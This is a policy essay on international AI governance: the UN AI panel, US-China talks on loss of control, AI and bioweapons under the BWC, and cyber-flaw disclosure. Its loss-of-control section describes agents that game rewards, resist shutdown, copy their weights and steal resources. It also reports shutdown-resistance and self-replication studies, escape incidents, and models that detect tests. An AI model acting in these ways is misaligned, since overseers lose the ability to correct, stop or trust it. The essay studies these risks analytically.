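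### How independent the UN panel is

The panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. UN staff helped with editing and drafting but answered to the panel on matters of substance. This partly reflects what governments had wanted, which was to confine the UN to administrative and logistical support, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

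Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had left open how its independence is "understood, secured and demonstrated". The objection is reasonable, because a promise to refuse instructions doesn't stop members from avoiding findings they know would anger the authorities at home. The panel also depends on governments for its future. Germany, Japan and Spain helped pay for its first report, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, and the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's mandate during its session that begins in September 2027. None of this shows that any government changed a finding, and three donors out of 193 states are very unlikely to have been able to buy one. But members who offended many governments would be risking the panel's survival.

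### What "scientific consensus" means in these reports

The UN panel's job includes documenting "international scientific consensus", which in practice means agreement among its 40 members on the subjects governments allowed them to discuss. The members describe their report as a "broad consensus" and add that nobody is expected to endorse every point. The report does not cover autonomous weapons, but citing that omission as evidence that the members think such weapons harmless would misuse the report.

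Bengio decided what the International AI Safety Report would cover. Governments influenced that choice less directly, by commissioning the report, naming its advisers and emphasising frontier AI in the Bletchley declaration, which the report later cited in support of its narrower scope.

Agreement between the two reports is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be, because many of the same people worked on both. Bengio is a co-chair of the UN panel. Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany sit on the panel and were senior advisers to the second edition of the AI Safety Report. Balaraman Ravindran, another panel member, was India's nominee for the first edition, and Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, was the UN's. The panel also cites the second edition repeatedly, including for its account of loss of control and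 its conclusion that existing governance is insufficient. Overlap is to be expected in a field with few senior experts.

The United Nations panel's mandate excluded military matters but left it free to criticise governments, and it did so within four months of its first meeting. It warned that leaving AI capabilities to a few companies and states might help authoritarians take power and make democratic governments less answerable to their people. It also wrote that AI lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations and control them more closely, and that states have growing incentives to use their hold over the media to shape what chatbots tell people. The panel includes experts from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, though those four governments seem unlikely to all endorse these statements.

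The panel is tactful in its criticism of governments. Its finding on media control comes from a study of 37 countries, none of which it names. Its passage on elections describes robocalls that imitated "a sitting Head of State" without saying which one, and mentions Romania, whose constitutional court annulled a presidential election, only in a footnote. This may be ordinary scientific caution, or it may be what allowed 40 people from nearly as many countries to publish together. Either way, a government can agree with the report's warnings about surveillance and assume they refer to other states.

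## Loss of control and self-copying AI

Rival governments' statements on catastrophic AI risks are most alike on loss of control, since a severe case would harm all of them. China and the European Union have both named the risk in official documents, as the United States did under President Biden. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel to notify each other of AI incidents, but neither country has promised to slow AI development or to allow any checks by the other.

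### How control could be lost

The systems that worry researchers most are agents, programs that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser. Control over an agent could fail in stages:

1. The agent pursues a goal its operators did not intend. Developers train agents by rewarding results they can measure, such as the number of software tests passed, and an agent may learn to collect the reward without doing the work. This is usually only a nuisance, because someone notices and corrects it.
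2. The agent resists correction. It doesn't need a will to live for this. A switched-off agent finishes nothing, so training that strongly rewards finishing can also teach an agent to get round whatever would stop it.
3. The agent copies itself. For this it needs its weights, the large file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and other computers that can run them.
4. The agent gains the resources to keep its copies going, for instance by renting servers with stolen payment details or by breaking into them.

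Once an AI system has copied itself to outside computers, its developer can do little to shut it down. A company in California can shut down its own machines, but not a copy running on a stolen account in a Brazilian data centre. The company would need help from the data centre's owner or the Brazilian police, and the copy might have moved to another computer before they acted. If the system disabled a hospital's network, the hospital could be in a country that had no part in building the system.

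Hardware offers some protection against self-copying AI, because the largest models run only on racks of expensive chips, and the owners of those chips tend to notice unauthorized use. Smaller models are easier to hide, though, and even a large one could do a lot of damage before anyone found it.

### What tests and incidents have shown

The United Nations scientific panel wrote in July 2026 that AI agents are already violating instructions, that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. The last finding is especially awkward for governments because it makes good test results less reassuring. The panel also wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". This is a weak finding on its own, since nobody can guarantee that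 a human employee will follow instructions either.

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) measured how often AI models interfere with being shut down. Thirteen models were each given a series of easy maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. It could allow the shutdown or disable the shutdown script. Results from more than 100,000 trials varied greatly between models, but some disabled the script up to 97 percent of the time even when explicitly instructed not to interfere.

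In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two Google DeepMind researchers, repeated the experiment with several models and found that the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority. This suggests the models were resisting in order to finish the task rather than to preserve themselves. The finding is only partly reassuring, because an agent set on finishing its task can resist correction just as effectively as one trying to preserve itself.

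Self-copying is harder than disabling a script. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, which divides self-copying into 20 groups of tasks, such as obtaining money, stealing model weights and keeping a copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in only nine groups. The models struggled to pass cloud companies' identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication. Models have since improved so much that this conclusion may well be out of date.

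Incidents outside the laboratory are more worrying. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in July 2026 and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations the same month. Welch also mentions models that acted outside the intended limits of safety tests, including Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

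These cases fall well short of a lasting loss of control, because no model is known to have stayed beyond its developer's reach. But they involved both American and Chinese companies, which makes it harder for either government to treat the problem as the other country's. Anthropic's case also shows that a developer may discover an escape only afterwards, and until it does, its government can't warn a rival.

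### What governments say at home

A Chinese standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, under the direction of the country's internet regulator. The first version, from 2024, already described AI that acquires outside resources, replicates itself and ends up "attempting to seize control from humans". The second made "preventing loss of control" a guiding principle and called for ways for people to halt a system in an emergency. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties of its own. China's emergency planning is probably better evidence that its leaders take the danger seriously. The national emergency plan, revised in early 2025, covers AI security incidents, and in April 2025 Xi Jinping called for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI.

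China may define loss of control more broadly than other states do. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that China considers AI's risks to the regime and the Communist Party as well as to international security. Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese regulator could therefore regard a model that freely criticised the Party as out of control, while an American or European official would probably think it was working normally.

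The European Union has the most precise wording on loss of control. Its July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists self-replication among the possible causes. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce with fines. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a first report if a model copies its own weights out of a company's systems. However, the Act exempts military and national security systems.

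American policy has changed the most. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. It listed "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" among the dangers. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 and days later announced a policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His AI Action Plan of July 2025 still called for research on controlling AI, but mainly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

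The administration has since partly reversed its position. Welch describes a pre-release review of frontier models that is officially voluntary but forceful in practice. But Trump has rejected calls to slow down, writing on social media that his leadership and regulatory authority were enough protection. Some US states have gone further. A California law in force since January 2026 includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user in its definition of catastrophic risk.

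Autonomous replication appears in fewer official texts than loss of control in general. The Chinese framework, the European code and the statement that governments signed at the 2024 Seoul AI summit mention it, but the outcomes that the United States and China announced in September 2026 do not. Well-known Chinese and Western scientists have jointly called for a ban on AI that copies itself without human approval.

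### What the two governments announced in Washington

US officials proposed the incident channel on 20 September 2026, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Under the proposal, the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. According to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), Bessent wanted the two leading AI countries to be more open with each other. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out controls on chip exports. China's commerce ministry later said that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

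Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Washington on 24 and 25 September. They reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but each government published a list of outcomes. The Chinese list is in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI.

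| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Yes | Yes |
| Human control of AI | Not in the passage on AI | Not in the list of outcomes |

The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to ABC News, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference in terms hardly matters in itself, but it is a reminder that one government may announce an agreement that the other does not think it made.

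The omission of human control matters more. Lonergan reports that China's separate account of the presidents' meeting included the statement that "AI must be kept under human control", but neither government listed human control among the things they had agreed on AI. It was a Chinese position rather than a joint commitment, though the United States had no evident reason to reject it. The two governments jointly committed to keep talking and to set up a channel.

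The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". In the same remarks, he said that respect between the two countries included respect for each other's social system, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Beijing would probably much rather discuss escaped models and criminals than how its own police use AI, which is partly why loss of control suits it as a topic.

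### From Washington to Shenzhen

玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, offered some of the most specific ideas for the next round of US-China talks. It proposed that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours are serious losses of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the outlet that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November.

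In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This plan is broader than the understanding on military decisions that he described after Shenzhen, and it came from a senior American official rather than from Beijing. But the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). EconoTimes reported that a week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

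In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should step up coordination, prevent AI risks and make sure AI always stays under human control, according to a Russian-language report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry reported that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

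BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, but it quoted the phrase "minimum guardrails" without attributing it or describing the guardrails. Relying on this would be a mistake, because a real agreement on minimum safeguards would have been the main AI news of the summit, and the Chinese foreign ministry would have had every reason to include it in its account. The phrase may be someone's loose description of the dialogue and the channel.

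It is also unclear whether the planned November exchange took place. On 24 November, a picture caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so Washington may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Neither government seems to have announced a separate meeting of officials. If there was no such meeting, the questions about which incidents to report are probably still open.

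### Where agreement stops

Trump rejected global regulation of AI in a speech to APEC leaders on the same day as his talks with Xi. That position is compatible with supporting a channel for warnings, because a channel leaves American companies free to build what they like, whereas a global rule might not. In September, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

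In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards. This may reflect concern about safety, but China also has less computing power than the United States, and a rule that slowed the leader would help China catch up. China's support for global rules is therefore not strong evidence that it would accept limits if it were ahead.

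The US and Chinese governments both say openly that they are racing. Bessent said in June that America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In its latest five-year plan, China's government tells the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development" (quoted in Lonergan). The rivalry also limits what companies will do on their own. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News. AI chips and export controls were still among the big disagreements after the Shenzhen summit (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

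Of the three levels of agreement, the United States and China have reached recognition, though Beijing has been much more explicit than Washington. They have also made small commitments to talk and to warn each other, but they have no verification. Lonergan notes that the dialogue and the channel include no means of checking or enforcing anything and would not change the balance of AI power.

### Is this only talk?

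A sceptic would say that governments endorse human control because they give up nothing by doing so. No company has to delay a model because Xi says people must stay in charge. The economist Robert Aumann made a sharper version of this argument in 1990, which applies to the stag hunt, game (a) above. A state that secretly plans to race gets 2 if its rival holds back and only 1 if the rival races too. It therefore gains by promising restraint whether or not it intends to keep the promise, so its rival learns nothing from the promise.

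The argument has a gap. Suppose a state promises restraint and expects its rival to believe it. The rival will then hold back, and the state does better by keeping its word, which gives it a payoff of 3 rather than 2. A promise can therefore help states that already nearly trust each other, but it can't do much for others, and it doesn't help at all in a prisoner's dilemma.

The case for the talks doesn't depend on the promises being sincere. Lonergan treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures and draws on Cold War precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled, and they used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The hotline was useful because both sides wanted to avoid an unintended war, even though it did not limit anyone's weapons. An escaped AI system could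 create a similar problem. If one broke into a Chinese power company from American servers, Beijing would want to know quickly whether it was under attack.

But a channel only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry refused to take a call from the US defence secretary. A hotline for AI incidents would also have a problem that a nuclear hotline doesn't. To warn Beijing about an escaped model, Washington would have to admit that an American company had lost control of it, and perhaps reveal what the model could do. Washington would be tempted to wait and hope to contain the model quietly. A government would most readily report escapes that its rival was about to discover anyway, when a warning is least useful.

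The record so far supports the sceptics. Nothing either government has agreed to on loss of control has required it to give up anything, and the one planned follow-up may not have happened. The channel still has some value, because it was easy to agree to and could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Before the Washington summit, Welch advised keeping expectations low and building the channels anyway, and this still seems right. Next, the two sides could publish a definition of a serious incident and a deadline for reporting it, as the EU's code already does for companies. They could also discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, as Gilad Abiri proposes in Caixin. The most convincing evidence against the sceptics would be an alert from one government about an escape that the other would not otherwise have discovered, because the sender would have to accept some embarrassment.

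## AI help with biological weapons

A pathogen released in one country could reach most others within weeks, and no government openly wants biological weapons. Rival states therefore have a common interest in keeping AI from helping anyone make them. The United States and China both signed the 2023 Bletchley declaration, which listed biotechnology among the areas where frontier AI risks were especially worrying. Both also belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned the weapons since 1975. But the convention has no inspectors, and its members have argued for decades about whether to add them.

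### Why rivals share this fear

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and had 189 members by 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Trump administration distrusts many international bodies but supports this treaty. Rubio (2025), in *Commemorating The 50th Anniversary Of The Biological Weapons Convention*, called the ban a "fundamental cornerstone of global peace and security".

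The Biological Weapons Convention covers weapons that nobody has invented yet. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the ban applies to any relevant material or technology unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A virus designed with AI would therefore be illegal, just as an existing virus would be, if someone meant it as a weapon. Member states must also stop people on their territory from making these weapons. That duty arguably extends to an AI company whose model could give a terrorist decisive help, but the convention doesn't specify what governments should require of such companies.

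Governments once worried mostly about each other's biological weapons programmes. In *Remarks by Dr. Liz Sherwood-Randall, Assistant to the President for Homeland Security*, Sherwood-Randall (2024) said they now also had to prepare for foreign terrorists and violent extremists at home. Her example was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to carry out a mass anthrax attack in the 1990s. Two years later it killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent. A group like this may not fear retaliation, and AI might supply some of the skill it lacks.

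### How much AI helps an attacker

An attacker needs knowledge, materials and practical skill. A chatbot can supply some of the knowledge, but it is less clear how far it can make up for a lack of laboratory practice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to work through five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

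Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI lowered their estimate of how much it had helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

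The group with AI still did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

The main comparison was weak because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rate they saw without AI, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. It is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it is little help in judging what trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes,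 could do with a model from late 2026.

Developers have assessed newer models themselves. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached its lower risk threshold, which covers help with existing chemical or biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic was judging its own products, and treating a model as dangerous is partly a precaution. Still, its assessments suggest that the trial's modest result is out of date as a guide to the best models.

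The United Nations scientific panel, which is allowed to study attacks by private groups but not by armies, wrote in July 2026 that AI is progressively lowering the expertise an attacker needs. It added that the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic remain "poorly understood". This uncertainty would matter most in negotiations over burdensome limits, since a state that thought AI gave attackers little help would have less reason to accept them.

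### Forbidden content or added ability

American policy has mostly focused on how much AI adds to an attacker's ability. Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked, addressed models that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use biological weapons. Trump's AI Action Plan still called for the government to evaluate frontier models for biological and other security risks. Earlier Chinese standards treated the subject as content that chatbots must not produce.

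These approaches can lead to different verdicts on the same model. A chatbot that refused to answer any question about weapons would satisfy a rule on content, but it might still help a patient user whose questions all looked innocent. A good test of added ability would reveal this. But such tests are slow and expensive, as the 2025 trial shows, so a government that wants to control thousands of chatbots quickly may prefer a list of forbidden answers.

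China has since moved towards the American approach. The first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024, describes AI reducing the skill that non-experts need to design, obtain and use biological weapons, in terms very close to those of Biden's order. The 2025 version adds the danger that extremists and terrorists could get weapons knowledge from AI models. The framework clearly recognises the risk, but guidance of this kind is weaker evidence that Chinese developers must measure uplift before they release a model. Even before the framework appeared, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) had found at least moderate overlap between American and Chinese documents on every major type of AI risk except privacy.

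### A ban without inspectors

Compliance with a ban on biological weapons is unusually hard to verify. A laboratory can use the same equipment and processes to make a medicine or a weapon, so an observer can't immediately tell which it is making. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible. AI could make verification harder still, because design work on a computer leaves less for an inspector to see. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a system of checks, but the United States refused to support it in 2001, and talks on verification have mostly stagnated since.

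So it was a surprise when Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". According to Fluegel, Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel urged diplomats to worry less about the technology and take advantage of the president's interest.

Little came of it. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a specialist with 29 years' experience of the convention's meetings, notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject. The United States submitted no working paper on the idea to the talks that December. Instead it held a lunchtime event whose flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as a topic. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help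 countries fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He returned to verification only in his final paragraph and did not link it to AI.

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI could improve how the convention's members collect, compare and interpret information, but cannot create a verification regime they have not agreed to. Software might detect, for instance, that a country's declarations did not match its scientific publications. But somebody would have to build the system and choose its data, and Russia or Iran would be unlikely to accept an accusation based on American software.

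### The negotiations in late 2026

The convention's members set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty. It is supposed to send recommendations to a review conference in 2027. CBW Events' account of the February 2026 session describes a clear consensus that the conference should create another group to study compliance and verification. Inspections would therefore not begin even if the conference succeeded, because members would still be discussing them.

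Members disagreed about what the new group should consider. Some insisted that all verification measures be legally binding, while others saw merit in combining binding and voluntary ones. The United States wanted to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to get rid of any they have. Many others wanted verification to apply more widely, and some wanted it to include Article X, which commits states to cooperate on peaceful uses of biology.

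By the end of August, members had agreed at least informally to 93.5 percent of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The percentage makes the talks look closer to success than they were, because the remaining text included some of the hardest disputes. Agreement on individual paragraphs was also provisional and would not bind any state if the whole report failed. The group works by consensus, so a single member can block everything. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, but the United States also stood alone on some points, including a passage on regional and gender balance among scientific experts.

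The group began its last scheduled session in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged it to reach consensus that week and warned that new tools were making biology's destructive capability "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he also listed things the convention lacks, including a permanent body to assess new science, a dedicated mechanism for cooperation and any means of verifying compliance. The draft would create the first two. A scientific body could regularly tell members what AI had changed, which would be useful even without inspectors.

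### Restricting biotechnology or sharing it

Countries that import biotechnology want to be able to challenge refused sales, while exporters want to decide for themselves whether a sale might contribute to a weapon. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists this dispute among the issues that remained deeply contested in August.

Both sides have a reasonable case. A country that cannot buy equipment may be unable to make its own vaccines, but an exporter cannot take back knowledge after a mistake. The dispute resembles game (c) above, where the solution was to offer the losing state something in return. Negotiators seem to be trying this. They have drafted the new mechanisms for science and for cooperation as a matching pair, because some delegations think the two need equal prominence. In August they settled a paragraph on limits to transfers, but only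 by recalling what earlier conferences had agreed.

Restrictions on AI could easily become part of this dispute. If companies offered their best biology models only to approved users, researchers in poorer countries might wait longest for approval. Their governments would probably see this safeguard against terrorists as another refused export and a way for rich countries to keep their lead in medicine.

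### Accusations of secret programmes

Governments agree that terrorists must not have biological weapons, but several suspect each other of developing them. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* states that Russia and North Korea are "known to possess" active offensive programmes, which both governments deny. The Washington Times (April 2025) described a US government report that raised concerns about China's compliance, including its research on toxins with possible dual uses. Russia has for years made claims about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine that Fluegel calls disinformation.

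The accusations are not equally credible. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining the convention, so history gives some reason to suspect Russia. But without inspections, a state can deny a true accusation and has no accepted way to disprove a false one.

The distrust affects the negotiations too. In August Russia pressed members to consider its proposal on military laboratories abroad. The United States tried to delete a mention of the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary set of biosecurity principles named after a Chinese city, while China refused any wording weaker than "acknowledge". In October Russia and 17 other countries asked Guterres to review the UN's mechanism for investigating possible use of chemical and biological weapons, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026).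 A review could improve the mechanism or weaken it, and Russia might someday be investigated under it.

AI could turn these suspicions into a security dilemma. A government that believes a rival has a secret programme will want AI to help it design vaccines against whatever the rival might release. For this, its scientists may study how dangerous pathogens could change, and other states could mistake that research for work on a weapon.

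### Models that nobody can recall

A company can block a user who asks its chatbot for help with a pathogen, as long as the model runs on the company's own computers. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model, retrain it to remove its safeguards and run it in private, and the developer cannot take it back. The UN panel illustrates this loss of control with the example of malicious software. The problem could be worse in biology, because engineers can often repair a software flaw in days, whereas a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute.

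The 2025 trial offers limited reassurance about open-weight models. Most participants failed even though they used models without safety classifiers, which is roughly what someone would have with an unprotected open-weight model of the same ability. However, later open-weight models are more capable, and developers cannot recall a model once they publish it, even if better evidence of danger emerges later.

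The panel also describes the drawbacks of restricting open-weight models. Developers in poorer countries have adapted these models for medical imaging and for predicting crop yields, and outsiders can examine them for faults. Companies or projects in France, the United Arab Emirates, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea release open-weight models, as well as those in the United States and China. A government with no frontier developer of its own may prefer a model that a foreign company cannot switch off.

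Restricting open-weight models would require both the US and Chinese governments to restrain companies they want to succeed, so this dispute does not simply divide the two countries. Trump's AI Action Plan encouraged such models, and Chinese companies have won many users abroad by releasing theirs. The more promising compromise is to test each model before publication, as many researchers advocate, and withhold only those that would substantially help an attacker. Governments would then have to agree on how much help is too much and persuade every capable developer to comply, since a single dangerous release would be available to everyone.

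## Cyberattacks by states that also fear them

Governments agree fairly easily about criminal hackers, but much less about the cyberattacks they carry out on each other. No government openly wants biological weapons, but many want to be able to break into foreign computers, and some, including the United States and Britain, acknowledge having military units for it. The same governments run hospitals, power grids and tax offices on software that everyone else uses, so they want protection from criminals and accidents, but they also want their own hackers to keep being able to break into foreign systems.

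Accidents worry governments partly because they can look like attacks. In November 2026, outages disrupted Microsoft's platforms and several US federal agencies, including the National Security Agency. Officials attributed most of the disruption to technical faults, but the Agriculture Department reported a security incident (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). A government that wrongly blamed a rival for an outage might retaliate, which is one reason to want something like the US–China incident channel.

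### Disclosing a flaw or keeping it

Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in software that controls water-treatment plants around the world, and its developer tells the government. Officials can report the flaw to the software's maker, which writes a fix that every plant can install, including plants in hostile countries. Or they can keep it secret so their own agencies can use it for spying or wartime sabotage, but then their own country's plants stay exposed to anyone else who finds it.

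The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for about five years. It told Microsoft after hackers stole the means to exploit the flaw, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. Many organisations had still not installed the fix in May, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts. The US and UK governments blamed North Korea. In June, malware that used the same flaw spread from Ukraine around the world. The two governments blamed Russia's military, but the malware also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

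As a rough calculation, keeping a flaw secret for another year is worthwhile for a country's agencies only if V is greater than qL, where V is the flaw's value to them over that year, q is the chance that someone else finds it in that time, and L is the expected damage if they do. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of them a year. At that rate, keeping a flaw secret is worthwhile if L is less than about 17 times V. If AI raised q to 50 percent, L would have to be less than twice V.

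AI therefore gives governments a reason to disclose more of the software flaws they find, because they can no longer assume that others will miss them. It also makes it easier to find another flaw once one is no longer secret. But a government that believes its AI is far ahead may expect to keep a flaw to itself for years. Disclosure can also help attackers, because a published fix shows them where the flaw was and makes organisations that are slow to install it easier targets.

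Two rivals might both be safer if they disclosed all the security flaws they know of, but they face a prisoner's dilemma. Playing the game repeatedly is unlikely to produce cooperation because neither side could detect cheating. No inspector can confirm that an agency has no undisclosed flaws, and an agency that opened its collection to inspection would make the collection worthless.

Some governments have procedures for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. In the United States, officials from several agencies weigh each flaw under rules that the White House published in 2017, and Britain has a similar process. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but the few it kept may have been the most dangerous. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry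 within 48 hours, and it restricts what researchers may tell foreign organisations. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were benefiting from the rule.

### What AI models can do, and what attackers have done

The United Nations scientific panel described rapid progress in AI's cyber abilities in July 2026 and named Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the latest high point. CyberGym, a standard test, asks a model to reproduce known flaws in real software across 1,507 tasks. The newest models, which developers had not released to the public, succeeded 83.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.6 percent for the previous generation and 22.6 percent a year earlier. Such models also found previously unknown flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Firefox's developers fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in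 2025 and 423 in April 2026, when they had help from advanced models.

The Firefox figure is probably more informative, because CyberGym only measures whether a model can reproduce flaws that someone else has already found. But many of the 423 repairs may be fixes for a backlog of old bugs, in which case the number should fall again. The repairs are good news for Firefox users, but the danger is greater for software that nobody is repairing, because the same ability helps attackers find flaws there.

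The panel notes that developers responded by restricting these models to selected organisations for defensive use. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

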